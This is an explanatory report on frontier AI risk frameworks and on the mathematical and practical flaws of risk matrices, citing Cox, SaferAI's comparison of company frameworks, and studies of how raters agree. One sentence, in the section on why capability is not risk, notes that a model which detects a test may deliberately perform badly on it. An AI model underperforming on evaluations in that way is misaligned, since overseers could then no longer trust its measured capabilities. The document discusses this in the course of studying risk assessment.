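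### Red and yellow lines

In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, published a framework for other developers to adopt. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applies it. Red lines mark outcomes the lab considers intolerable, and yellow lines give early warning of them. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone and suitable for routine release. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and controlled release. If a model is in the red zone, the developer must suspend development or deployment. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites one biological red line, which is lowering the barriers to acquiring and spreading harmful biological agents.

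The lab tested 18 models available by July 2025 and found none in the red zone. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation. For biological and chemical risks, the lab could not rule out that most were in the yellow zone too, and concluded that it needed more detailed threat modelling to assess these risks further. Its test scores measured what the models knew and could do, but did not establish what an attacker could achieve with them.

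The Shanghai framework is meant to cover a model's capability, its deployment environment (where and under what controls people use it), and the threat source, which may be a malicious user or the model itself. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, adds society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, and uses all four to estimate likelihood and severity. It is for open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download the numbers that determine how the model behaves.

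The extra considerations make a large difference for open-weight models. A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse and close accounts. Once the weights are public, a skilled team can strip out the safeguards and republish the model, and people with no special skill can then download the unsafe version. Tse and colleagues therefore assess what a well-resourced attacker could get out of the model after further training, and treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one. Whether a model is acceptable could also depend on how strong a society's defences are.

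This restores much of what a pure capability tier leaves out. But Tse and colleagues recommend judging the considerations together instead of testing each one separately, and they provide no scale or formula for combining them. Two assessors could put the same model in different zones, and it would be hard to show which one was wrong.

### Why capability is not risk

There are good reasons to rate capability. A developer can test whether a model gives correct advice about a dangerous laboratory procedure. The probability that someone uses the advice to kill more than 50 people depends on how many people want to, what materials they can get and whether the police stop them, and there is no long record of such attacks to estimate it from. Microsoft chose qualitative thresholds because they are flexible while understanding of AI risk is still developing, and it calls for better ways to include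 factors outside the model.

Capability also depends less than likelihood on how an attacker reacts. A model that can write working attack software does not lose that ability when a criminal reads the risk assessment. This advantage of rating capability is weaker when the model itself is the threat, because a model that detects a test may deliberately perform badly on it.

But the same capability can produce very different risks. Suppose a group trying to make a weapon has a 0.1% chance of success without a model and a 1% chance with it. If ten groups try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds rises from about 1% to 9.6%. The model belongs in the same tier whether one group tries or ten, although the risk is almost ten times as high with ten.

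The Oxford-led review *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) argues that capability thresholds mainly capture whether harm is possible and often neglect outside factors, including who the attackers are. Developers find it harder to justify how strong their safeguards should be because the thresholds are not tied to a particular accident or attack. Thresholds also work poorly for harms that performance tests do not reveal, such as violations of fundamental rights.

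Older industries set numerical limits on likelihood. Ziosi and colleagues cite American aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing must not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. A comparable rule for AI would set a maximum yearly chance of an incident with more than 50 deaths. OpenAI's framework sets that threshold for deaths but no maximum chance.

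Such a rule would let people compare AI with other dangers, but an estimate for deliberate attacks would become outdated when attackers changed their plans. Ziosi and colleagues list tying the criteria for acceptable risk to actual harms as an open problem, and point to recent proposals for numerical tiers and models of specific scenarios.

### Twelve frameworks compared

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, checked whether any developer had set such a limit. The researchers, from the organisation SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (an exemplary commitment). One or two researchers made the first assessment, and two others reviewed all the scores. The peer ceiling in the table is what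 a company would score if it matched the highest score any of the twelve received on each criterion.

| Area | Median | Highest score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

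None of the twelve companies defined acceptable risk as a combination of probability and severity. xAI came closest to a numerical limit, with a threshold of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, but gave no probability. Google DeepMind linked its capability levels to a heightened risk of severe harm without defining either term. The version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026 also used capability thresholds. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for numerical thresholds, often because they used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much uplift was meaningful.

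Cohere, which rates the likelihood and severity of harms from low to very high, scored highest of all on prioritizing the most severe and probable risks, but lowest overall, at 8%. A developer can therefore rate both likelihood and severity while making few other commitments, such as plans for testing models or halting development.

The low scores partly reflect a demanding benchmark, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods. Stelling and colleagues assessed only the commitments in the frameworks, so a company with careful but unpublished practices would score badly. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, the company that came third with 24%. The finding that no company stated an acceptable probability depends much less on the researchers' judgement than the percentages do.

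Some companies measure a new model's risk against a baseline that changes as other models come out. Stelling and colleagues found clauses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks that allowed the companies to consider competitors' practices when deciding whether their own safeguards were adequate. Anthropic reasoned that if another developer had already released a similarly dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, its own model would add little risk. Each release can add little risk while the total keeps growing. If five releases in a row each raise the yearly chance of a disaster by 10% of its previous level, the chance ends up 61% higher than at the start. Ziosi and colleagues warn that companies may not notice such an increase if they compare each model only with the latest ones.

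Ten of the twelve companies also scored 10% or less for monitoring factors outside their models, such as attackers' skills and the falling cost of drawing dangerous abilities out of a model. A company that tests only its model won't notice when criminals get better at using it.

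## What the grid loses: range compression and rank reversal

A change outside the model or the car can make a rating wrong, but a matrix can also misrank risks that never change. Suppose for now that an assessor knows the exact probability and size of every loss, and that neither changes. Any error in the ranking must then come from sorting the numbers into categories.

### Different risks in one cell

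In a matrix whose categories each span a factor of ten, one likelihood band might run from 1% to 10% a year and one severity band from $1 million to $10 million. A 1.1% chance of losing $1.1 million and a 9.9% chance of losing $9.9 million then fall in the same cell, although the expected losses are $12,100 and $980,100 a year, an 81-fold difference. A safeguard that prevents the loss and costs $200,000 a year would be worth buying for the second risk but not the first, yet both risks get the same rating.

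Range compression also hides progress. Cutting the larger risk from 9.9% a year to 1.1% removes eight-ninths of its expected loss but leaves the rating unchanged, while cutting a different risk from 10.1% to 9.9% removes 2% and lowers the rating by a level. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) concludes that a safety budget cannot be divided well on the basis of these categories. The grid also omits the cost of each remedy, which is needed to set a sensible budget.

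The compression has no limit where a category is open-ended. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014) summarises a critique by Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel, who study decisions in the oil industry. In their example, the top severity band covers every loss above $20 million. A loss of $50 billion, about what the Macondo oil-well blowout cost BP, falls in the same band as one just over $20 million, though it is 2,500 times as large. A Wolters Kluwer article describes a similar problem in the International Civil Aviation Organization's example severity table. The table has no separate category for one or two deaths, so an accident of that size is grouped with the loss of an aircraft and mass casualties. OpenAI's threshold of more than 50 deaths is also open-ended, so it covers both 51 deaths and five million.

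Equal-width categories have the same fault at the low end. The highest probability in an 80–100% band is only 1.25 times the lowest, but in a 0–20% band the ratio has no limit.

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, measured the effect using twelve infections that a blood transfusion can pass on. They took the frequencies mostly from Canadian blood donors between 1987 and 1996 and gave each infection a severity score from 10 to 100,000. The matrix rated ten of the twelve as low risk. Among those ten, frequency multiplied by severity ranged from about 0.003 to 3, so risks that differed by a factor of up to about a thousand received the same label.

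The grid also loses information about how uncertain an assessor is. An estimate of "somewhere between 0.5% and 20%" covers parts of three tenfold bands, but the assessor can enter only one. An estimate of "between 4% and 5%" looks much vaguer than it is when entered in the 1–10% band. Krisper includes both problems in his list of 24 faults in matrices. The UK Ministry of Defence suggests drawing error bars on the grid instead of a single point, which preserves the uncertainty of the first estimate but not the precision of the second.

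### A smaller risk with a higher rating

Rank reversal happens near the edges of cells. On the same tenfold grid, a 9% chance of losing $9 million has an expected loss of $810,000. An 11% chance of losing $1.1 million has an expected loss of $121,000, less than a sixth as much. Both losses are in the $1–10 million band, so the eightfold difference in severity doesn't affect the rating. But 11% falls in the next likelihood band up, so the smaller risk gets the higher rating.

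On a tenfold grid that adds its labels, a risk can outrank another whose expected loss is almost ten times as large. This is because the expected losses in any cell span a factor of 100, while each level starts only ten times higher than the one below, so neighbouring levels overlap. Levels two or more apart don't overlap, so the grid always puts them in the right order. If likelihood and severity are independent and spread evenly across each cell on a logarithmic scale, the grid misorders risks from neighbouring levels in about one of every 24 comparisons.

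Many matrices are less orderly than this and can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. *Risk matrices* (Pickering, 2010) gives an example from a matrix with five equal-width bands. A 10% chance of a loss half as bad as the worst possible is rated "medium", with an expected loss of 5% of the worst. A 5% chance of a loss 65% as bad as the worst is rated "high", though its expected loss is only about 3%.

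Mixing a linear scale with a logarithmic one makes reversals larger, because a step on one axis is then worth much more than a step on the other. Suppose likelihood has bands of 20 percentage points, severity has tenfold bands, and the matrix adds the band numbers. A 70% chance of losing $5 million is two likelihood bands above a 30% chance of losing $50 million and one severity band below it. It therefore scores one point higher, although its expected loss is $3.5 million and the other risk's is $15 million.

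Cox's best-known example, which Krisper retells, uses MIL-STD-882C, an earlier edition of the American military standard. One machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. The first therefore spills 5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces, or 52.5 pounds, a week. Both arguably count as Frequent, the top category, which has no upper limit, so the grid ignores the fact that the first machine spills 840 times as often. An ounce is a negligible spill and ten pounds a marginal or critical one, so the grid rates the first machine medium and the second high, even though the first spills more than five times as much fuel.

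The example assumes that only the total weight matters. If ten pounds at once could reach a river or catch fire, while single ounces evaporate harmlessly, the higher rating might be right. But an assessor would then need to estimate the damage from each kind of spill, and the grid would still give 840 spills a week the same rating as one.

### Cox's three conditions

Since some reversals are unavoidable, Cox asks what a matrix must do at a minimum. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* sets out his argument step by step. It applies to grids whose axes run from 0 to 1 in equal steps, with green for the lowest risks and red for the highest, and it measures risk as probability times consequence. Cox sets three conditions:

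- Weak consistency: every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
- Betweenness: a risk whose probability and consequence both grow gradually cannot go from green to red without passing through another colour.
- Consistent colouring: risks of equal size get the same colour.

No grid can fully meet the last condition. Risks of equal size lie on a curve, because a higher probability offsets a smaller consequence, but the edges of cells are straight, so every such curve cuts through cells. Cox applies the condition only to red and green, and allows the unavoidable inconsistencies only in the colours between them.

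Even weak consistency rules out many designs. Suppose a red cell sits directly above a green one, with the boundary at a probability of 0.4, and both cover consequences from 0.8 to 1. A risk with probability 0.39 and consequence 0.99 is green and has an expected loss of 0.386. A risk with probability 0.41 and consequence 0.81 is red and has an expected loss of 0.332. The green risk is larger, which violates weak consistency. The same happens wherever a red cell shares an edge with a green one, so a weakly consistent matrix needs at least three colours.

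The bottom row, where probabilities go down to zero, can't contain a red cell either. A 1% chance of the worst possible loss has an expected loss of 0.01, which is less than the 0.036 for a risk in the green corner cell of a five-by-five grid with probability and consequence both at 0.19. By the same reasoning, the left column can't contain a red cell.

With all three conditions together, the left column and the bottom row must be entirely green, and the column and row next to them cannot contain any red. A three-by-three grid with three colours then has only one possible pattern, with a single red cell in the top right corner. A four-by-four grid also has only one, with four red cells in that corner. Krisper notes that a five-by-five grid has two. One of them has 3 red cells, 5 yellow and 17 green:

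| Probability | Consequence 0–0.2 | 0.2–0.4 | 0.4–0.6 | 0.6–0.8 | 0.8–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8–1 | Green | Green | Yellow | Red | Red |
| 0.6–0.8 | Green | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Red |
| 0.4–0.6 | Green | Green | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| 0.2–0.4 | Green | Green | Green | Green | Green |
| 0–0.2 | Green | Green | Green | Green | Green |

Few organisations would want to use this grid, because it colours a 39% chance of the worst possible loss green. The pattern is logically consistent, but only because equal steps from 0 to 1 leave most real dangers in the bottom row. If the lowest likelihood band started at one in a million instead of zero, the argument against red in the bottom row would no longer hold, and a rare catastrophe could have a more serious colour.

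Where the lowest band does reach zero, the rule is useful in practice. Pickering observes that a meteorite strike is catastrophic for the person it hits, so many matrices rate it above low and call for some preventive action, however negligible its likelihood. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) describes a similar problem in weather forecasting. The UK Met Office's matrix gives a Yellow Warning in some cells of its bottom row, and severe weather is always at least "unlikely", so forecasters who followed the matrix literally would never stop warning. The Met Office avoids this by requiring a minimum likelihood before it issues a warning. Taggart and Wilke, of Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, designed their own matrix with no warnings in the left column or bottom row, as Cox's theorem requires.

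### How many pairs a matrix can rank

Cox's most quoted finding is that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. Pickering gives the calculation behind a figure of this size, from a 2009 book chapter by Cox. For a five-by-five grid with 3 red cells and 17 green ones, it is:

3/25 × 17/25 = 0.082

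This is the chance that the first hazard falls in a red cell and the second in a green one. It assumes that the cells have equal widths, that probability and consequence are independent, and that every value of each is equally likely, so a hazard is as likely to land in one cell as in another. Only pairs with one red and one green hazard count, because other pairs' colours don't guarantee which risk is greater. Including pairs in which the green hazard comes first doubles the result to 16%.

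The matrix can still rank a pair correctly even if the pair doesn't count. With the pattern in the table above and the same assumptions, about 52% of pairs get the same colour, so the matrix doesn't rank them. Another 32% differ by one colour, such as yellow and green. Most of these are in the right order, because each yellow cell overlaps in size with at most five of the 17 green cells, and each red cell with at most three of the five yellow ones. Multiplying out the limits of each cell shows that the colours can reverse at most 8% of all pairs. The matrix therefore ranks at least 40% of pairs correctly, and its main weakness is that it leaves about half of them tied.

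The under-10% figure therefore measures what the colours can guarantee, and quoting it as an accuracy rate understates how accurate the matrix is. But the assumption of evenly spread, independent hazards makes the matrix look better than it is, because real hazards rarely fit that description.

### When the matrix is worse than guessing

Cox shows that a matrix can do worse than a coin toss when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that the more severe harms are the less frequent ones. Take a two-by-two grid that splits both axes at 0.5. Low probability with low consequence is a low risk, high with high is a high risk, and the other two cells are medium. Now suppose that the hazards all lie on a line:

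probability = 0.75 − consequence

The expected loss is then consequence × (0.75 − consequence). Some points along the line are:

| Consequence | Probability | Expected loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.035 | Medium |
| 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.110 | Medium |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.135 | Low |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.141 | Low |
| 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.135 | Low |
| 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.090 | Medium |
| 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.035 | Medium |

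Hazards with consequences between 0.25 and 0.5 fall in the low cell. Their expected losses are 0.125 at the two ends of that range and higher in between. Every other hazard on the line is rated medium and has an expected loss of less than 0.125. Whenever the matrix rates two of these hazards differently, it ranks them in the wrong order.

If the consequences are spread evenly along the line, a third of the hazards are rated low and two-thirds medium. Four out of nine random pairs of hazards then get different ratings, and all of those pairs are ranked in the wrong order. If the user tosses a coin to rank the other five-ninths, about 28% of all pairs end up in the right order, compared with 50% if the user tossed a coin for every pair.

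Real lists of hazards often slope the same way. Vatanpour and colleagues explain that organisations have already worked to make the most serious accidents rare. A factory that had a fatal explosion every month would be closed or rebuilt. Few people would bother to list a harm that is both trivial and rare. The remaining hazards are mostly rare catastrophes and frequent small harms, with some moderate ones between them, and the moderate ones can have the largest expected losses.

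Vatanpour and colleagues used the transfusion data to check how much this matters. Frequency and severity had a rank correlation of −0.81, where −1 would mean that frequency always fell as severity rose. The matrix still ranked the observed infections correctly. The two medium ones, cytomegalovirus and Epstein-Barr virus, scored 40 and 90, and none of the low ones scored above 3. The researchers found a reversal only after they fitted a curve to the data and generated four more infections from it. The matrix rated two of these medium, with scores of 0.21 and 0.5. It rated TT virus, which is common among donors but causes little harm, low, with an observed score of 3.

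Vatanpour and colleagues conclude that Cox's concern is valid but had limited practical scope in their data. The reversal they found came from how they coloured the cells. Their bands are roughly tenfold on both axes. If they had numbered the bands from the bottom and added the two numbers, TT virus would have scored 6 + 1 = 7 and both of the generated infections 6, which is the right order.

Julian Talbot, a defender of matrices, replies that Cox's criticisms apply to poorly designed ones and that hardly anyone uses a two-by-two grid. He is right that the calculation above does not show that a typical five-by-five matrix is worse than guessing. But if a company has already reduced its risks until their expected losses are all within a factor of ten of each other, even a well-designed grid with tenfold steps can't reliably rank them. The ratings then depend mostly on which side of a boundary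 each risk falls.

### Thirty papers from the oil industry

To study how engineers use risk matrices in practice, Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel searched OnePetro, a library of oil and gas papers, and found 527 that mentioned them. They dropped 120 published before 2000, kept the 68 that recommended matrices as best practice and demonstrated one, and removed those that repeated an example. This left 30 papers, on topics such as equipment inspection and workplace safety. Because these papers were all published by the industry's advocates of matrices, they can't show how often a matrix led a company to a bad decision.

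According to JPT, most of the papers it examined coloured the cells inconsistently, with some red cells standing for smaller risks than some yellow ones. The scores also ran in different directions. In 25 of the papers, a higher score meant a more probable or more serious event, and in the other five a lower score did.

Whether the scales ascend or descend should not affect the ranking, but it can when the matrix multiplies the scores. Suppose hazard A has likelihood 5 and severity 2 on ascending scales from 1 to 5, and hazard B has likelihood 3 and severity 4. The products are 10 and 12, so B ranks first. If the scales are reversed so that 1 is the highest likelihood or severity, A scores 1 × 4 = 4 and B scores 3 × 2 = 6. Lower scores are now more urgent, so A ranks first. Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix*, a report of a talk by Bratvold, describes a drilling example in which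 ascending scores put "severe losses" ahead of preventing a blowout, an uncontrolled release from the well, and reversing the scale changed the order.

Adding the scores instead of multiplying them would avoid this reversal. Each descending score is 6 minus the ascending one, so each descending total is 12 minus the ascending total, and the order of the hazards stays the same. In the example above, A and B tie at 7 on ascending scales and at 5 on descending ones. The reversal comes from multiplying ordinal labels as if the products were meaningful, and a company can stop doing that and still keep the matrix.

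Moving the category boundaries can also change the ranking of the risks. Thomas and his co-authors kept the first category on each axis fixed and varied a multiplier that set the ranges of the middle ones. The ranking depended on the multiplier except when they varied the severity ranges under ascending scores. In the earlier example of rank reversal, moving the boundary between the likelihood bands from 10% to 12% would put the 11% risk in the same cell as the 9% risk, and the reversal would become a tie. Companies usually take their boundaries from an internal best-practice document, although there is no scientific method for choosing them.

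The researchers also wanted to measure how far each matrix distorted the sizes of the risks it displayed. They adapted the "lie factor", a measure of how far the sizes in a graphic depart from the quantities they represent. None of the 30 papers gave enough numbers to calculate it. Readers could see which cell a risk was in, but couldn't work out how much larger it was than a risk in another cell.

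### What better grids can repair

Logarithmic axes are the most useful repair. Levine argues in *Improving risk matrices* (2012) that they distinguish better between hazards whose risks differ greatly in size. But some range compression remains, because if each cell spans a factor of ten on both axes, risks in the same cell can still differ by up to a factor of 100. Vatanpour and colleagues report that Levine also accepts that a matrix is often uninformative and occasionally misleading when frequency and severity are negatively correlated.

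People also seem to read such grids better. The Winton Centre's *Which risk should I fix?* describes a study of a redesigned matrix whose cells get larger as the risk increases. The centre found that the design helped people make rational decisions when they compared risks, though they still got only 11 of 18 comparisons right. The British government adopted this shape for its 2020 risk register.

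Baybutt (2015), in *Addressing Issues in the Design and Use of Risk Matrices*, goes further and ties each cell to a limit on tolerable risk. His example for accidents at a chemical plant has tenfold bands on both axes, and the number in each cell is how many tenfold reductions in frequency the plant must make. An accident that happens up to once in 10,000 years and kills up to 100 people is in a cell marked 3, so safeguards must make it a thousand times less frequent, which cuts expected deaths from one per 100 years to one per 100,000 years. Cells with the same number lie along a diagonal of equal expected loss.

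Baybutt's matrix uses the upper limit of each band, so range compression makes it cautious. An accident at the bottom of its likelihood and severity bands would get almost a hundred times more protection than it needs, but no accident placed in the right cell would get too little. This is expensive, though it may be a reasonable price for a simple rule at a chemical plant. The matrix is less helpful to someone with a fixed budget, who has to take money from one safeguard to pay for another.

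Adding more categories reduces range compression, but slowly. With two bands for every factor of ten on each axis, the risk within a cell varies by a factor of 10 instead of 100. To get that below a factor of 2, the designer needs seven bands for every factor of ten. A likelihood axis from one in a million to certainty would then have 42 rows. Few assessors could say which of 42 rows a rare accident belongs in, and those who could might as well record its likelihood as a number.

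The same is true of boundaries that exactly follow the curves of equal expected loss. They would remove rank reversal between levels, because each level would be a range of expected losses. But an assessor must know a risk's probability and size to place it near a curved boundary, and Pickering notes that someone who knows both can rank the risks without a matrix. The grid might still be a good way to show risks to a manager, with each risk plotted as a point on logarithmic axes and labelled with its expected loss.

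All of these grids work worst in the corner with the highest severity and the lowest likelihood. Primatech, a process-safety consultancy, warns that this cell covers the largest part of the range of possible risks, so the events that matter most in process safety have the most uncertain ratings. A designer can add bands there, such as one for each factor of ten above 50 deaths, but the assessor still needs evidence to choose between them.

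### Splitting a risk into smaller ones

An assessor can lower a rating without reducing the danger by listing one accident as several, which the UK Ministry of Defence calls accident splitting. Suppose a tank has a 12% chance each year of a leak that costs $2 million. On the tenfold grid, it belongs in the band above 10%. If the assessor lists valve leaks and pipe leaks as separate accidents with a 6% chance each, both fall in the 1–10% band and get a lower rating. The total expected loss is still $240,000 a year. A matrix has no rule for recombining the two entries, because it can't be used to work out how many low risks equal a medium one.

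Splitting by severity has the same effect, and Taggart and Wilke found a way to prevent it. In their example, a forecaster rates moderate, severe and extreme rain separately, and a probability below 10% never triggers a warning. A forecast that gives each category a 9% chance triggers no warning, but one that gives moderate rain an 11% chance and the other two no chance triggers a Yellow Warning. Yet the first forecast has a 27% chance of at least moderate rain, including a 9% chance of extreme rain.

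They replace the separate categories with nested ones, which are moderate or worse, severe or worse, and extreme. The forecaster rates the likelihood of each, and the highest resulting level becomes the warning. The first forecast now has chances of 27%, 18% and 9%, so its warning is at least as high as the second's. The same change would help with the slippery floor, where an assessor had to choose between rating a sprained wrist and rating a death. But an assessor can still split one danger by cause, as with the valve and the pipe, and correcting that requires adding up the probabilities.

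### Is expected loss the right test?

All these errors are measured against expected loss, a standard that is open to dispute for catastrophes. A government may reasonably consider a 1% chance of 1,000 deaths worse than ten certain deaths, because the larger disaster could overwhelm hospitals or destroy a town. Wall would leave such valuations to the decision-maker, but the research he cites on how people make choices suggests the opposite preference, because people become less sensitive to losses as the losses grow. Researchers describe this by raising the loss to a power between 0.5 and 0.8. With a power of 0.7, a loss a hundred times larger feels only about 25 times as bad.

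Some of the criticisms depend on this choice. In Cox's two-by-two case, suppose the decision-maker gives extra weight to catastrophes by squaring the consequence before multiplying it by the probability. The hazard with consequence 0.6 and probability 0.15 then scores 0.054, and the one with consequence 0.3 and probability 0.45 scores 0.041, so the matrix was right to rate the first higher. It still overrates frequent small harms, since it gives the hazard with consequence 0.2 and probability 0.55 the same medium rating as the first, though that hazard scores only 0.022.

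Other errors remain under any plausible weighting of losses. A 9% chance of losing $9 million is worse than an 11% chance of losing $1.1 million whether the decision-maker squares the losses or raises them to the power of 0.7. A 9.9% chance of losing $9.9 million is worse than a 1.1% chance of losing $1.1 million for anyone who prefers smaller and less likely losses, but the matrix puts both in the same cell.

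## How far raters agree, and the case for keeping the matrix

The calculations so far assumed that the assessor knows the exact probability and size of each loss. In practice, assessors estimate both, and two assessors may put the same hazard in different cells because they understand the labels differently or make different assumptions about the hazard.

### What people take "unlikely" to mean

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, defines its probability words in a table. "Very unlikely" means a chance below 10%, and "unlikely" means below 33%. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested whether readers understand the words this way. In the study, 223 people from the University of Illinois community read 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report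 and estimated the probability that the writers of each sentence had in mind. One group saw only the words, and another could click to open the IPCC's table. A third group saw the official numerical range beside each word, and a fourth saw a narrower range.

When the sentence gave no numbers, participants' median estimate for "very unlikely" was 33%, the same as for "unlikely". On a matrix, these words would label different rows. A quarter of participants took "very likely", which officially means over 90%, to mean less than 70%. When the sentence included a numerical range, the median for "very unlikely" fell to 17%, and the share of estimates outside the official definitions fell from 53% to 41%. Access to the table helped only slightly.

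Some of the confusion may have come from the wording of the sentences. Three of the six that used "unlikely" or "very unlikely" contained a double negative, such as one calling it unlikely that cyclones would not become more intense. But people also interpreted the positive words as closer to 50% than intended. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) reports the same pattern in all 25 samples of a much larger survey of the public, which had almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages.

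Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, ran a similar experiment with sentences from US intelligence reports and 924 members of the public. They measured how much each reader's range for a word overlapped with the official range. The average overlap was 32% with words alone, 39% with a link to the definitions, and 66% with the official range in brackets after the word. Only 47% of those given the link opened it.

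The measure penalised readers for interpreting a term more narrowly than the official range. Someone who took "likely" to mean 60–75% scored 60%, although that range lies within the official 55–80%. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, reanalysed the data without this penalty. The overlap rose to 51% for words alone and 82% for brackets, so the advantage of brackets remained.

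Assessors may therefore rely on the words alone if they have to look up a matrix's definitions in an appendix. Printing the range beside each row is an easy improvement, and it matters even more when an assessment passes between organisations. "Likely" starts at 55% in US intelligence reports, but *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists a lower limit of 60% for NATO and 66% for the IPCC.

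The participants in these experiments interpreted probability words, whereas an assessor has to choose one. The same variation should still make ratings inconsistent, because two engineers who both put the chance of an accident at 15% may pick different rows. Wintle and colleagues also cite research in which people interpreted a probability word differently depending on how severe the outcome was. If assessors do the same, severity affects the likelihood rating as well as the severity rating, and the two axes are no longer independent.

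None of the experiments covered the tiny probabilities that matter for catastrophes. The lowest phrase that Wintle and colleagues tested, "almost no chance", officially means 1–5%, and participants read it as higher. If an AI developer writes "remote" to mean one in a million and a regulator reads it as 5%, the two figures differ by a factor of 50,000. This could happen because the EU's Code of Practice lets developers express probabilities in words.

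### Engineers rating a driverless pod

Engineers may also disagree about the hazard itself. Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017), in *Towards increased reliability by objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)*, asked twelve people with experience of car safety to rate two hazards for a driverless pod under ISO 26262. The pod had no steering wheel or pedals and a top speed of 25 km/h. In one hazard it runs into a pedestrian or cyclist, and in the other it brakes when it shouldn't. Eight of the raters were functional-safety specialists who had taken part in the standard's international committee discussions.

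The participants worked in three groups of four, and each group had to agree on its ratings. There were four rounds of 25 minutes, and the researchers shuffled the groups after the first and third. Before the third round, they handed out rules for rating severity and controllability. The severity rules, for example, used the type of obstacle and the speeds of the pod and the obstacle. The resulting grades were:

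| Round | Pod hits a pedestrian or cyclist | Pod brakes unexpectedly |
|---|---|---|
| 1: no rules | A, B, C | QM, A, B |
| 2: no rules, new groups | QM, C, C | QM, A, A |
| 3: rules, same groups as round 2 | Three different grades | Three different grades |
| 4: rules, new groups | Still up to two levels apart | A, A, A |

Before the groups had the rules, one would have required no special safety work on the collision, while the other two wanted the second-strictest grade. At first, the rules made agreement worse. The groups eventually agreed on a grade for the braking hazard, but one still rated the injuries more severe than the others did. Since the grade depends on the sum of the three ratings, that group must have rated exposure or controllability lower.

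The researchers had written no rules for exposure because they expected everyone to choose the highest rank, but the ratings varied widely. Controllability ratings varied more once the rules were in use. The researchers had shortened the rules for the workshop and left out details such as the type of collision, so the groups made their own assumptions.

Clear rules can also lead raters to agree on a wrong answer. In several cases these rules classed a pod travelling below 11 km/h as harder to control than one travelling at 11–16 km/h, with no reason given, and the researchers had told participants not to question the rules.

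With only three groups, the study can't show how often engineers disagree on real projects. No group did the last two rounds without the rules, so practice may explain the agreement in round 4. Engineers on a real project would also have more time and information. But the participants were experienced, and they still differed by up to three grades.

Giving raters more time may not make them agree. Ball and Watt (2013), in *Further Thoughts on the Utility of Risk Matrices*, studied ratings of hazards in public leisure activities, including travel. Different assessors rated the same hazard vastly differently, and their ratings remained widely scattered after lengthy reflection and learning. Ball and Watt attribute the differences to people's worldviews and beliefs, and conclude that a matrix may be of little or no benefit in this setting.

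Replacing the categories with numbers does not remove this kind of disagreement. Khastgir and colleagues cite a review that found teams doing quantitative risk analysis also reached significantly different results. Ratings of attacks also depend heavily on which attacker the assessors imagine, as with the electromagnetic attack that Breier and Hou scored. Two teams could both score that attack correctly and still disagree if they had not first agreed on the attacker.

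### Avoiding the ends of the scale

People may also avoid the highest and lowest categories, which is called centring bias. Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* reports an analysis by Douglas Hubbard, a critic of common risk-management methods, in which 75% of the answers on a five-point scale were 3 or 4. If people used all five levels equally, the share would be 40%.

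If both axes of a five-by-five matrix showed this pattern independently, about 56% of hazards (0.75 × 0.75) would fall in four of the 25 cells. Many hazards would be tied, and much of the ranking would depend on whether an assessor picked a 3 or a 4.

Wolters Kluwer also gives a figure of 75% for ratings of probability, which it credits to work by Thomas and Bratvold. But clustering alone does not prove bias, because the hazards on a typical list may really be moderate. A proper test needs hazards whose true likelihood and severity are known. The experiments on probability words compared readers' answers with official ones and found that readers did move towards the middle of the scale, but reading a word is a different task from rating a hazard.

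If the bias is real, it distorts the ratings of rare catastrophes on both axes. An assessor who avoids the ends of the scale might rate such a risk as likelihood 2 and severity 4 instead of likelihood 1 and severity 5. If the matrix score is the sum of the two ratings, the total is still 6, but the risk no longer appears in the catastrophic column, where a manager would look for it.

### The defenders' case

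Many engineers and managers know these problems and still use matrices. *Is there value in a 'one size fits all' approach* (Nicholls and Carroll, 2017) describes matrices as one of the most favoured tools in risk assessment, partly because they look simple and transparent. Cox, whose mathematical results are the best-known criticism of matrices, thought they were too widespread and convenient for people to want to give them up. He advised using them with caution and carefully explaining the judgements behind them.

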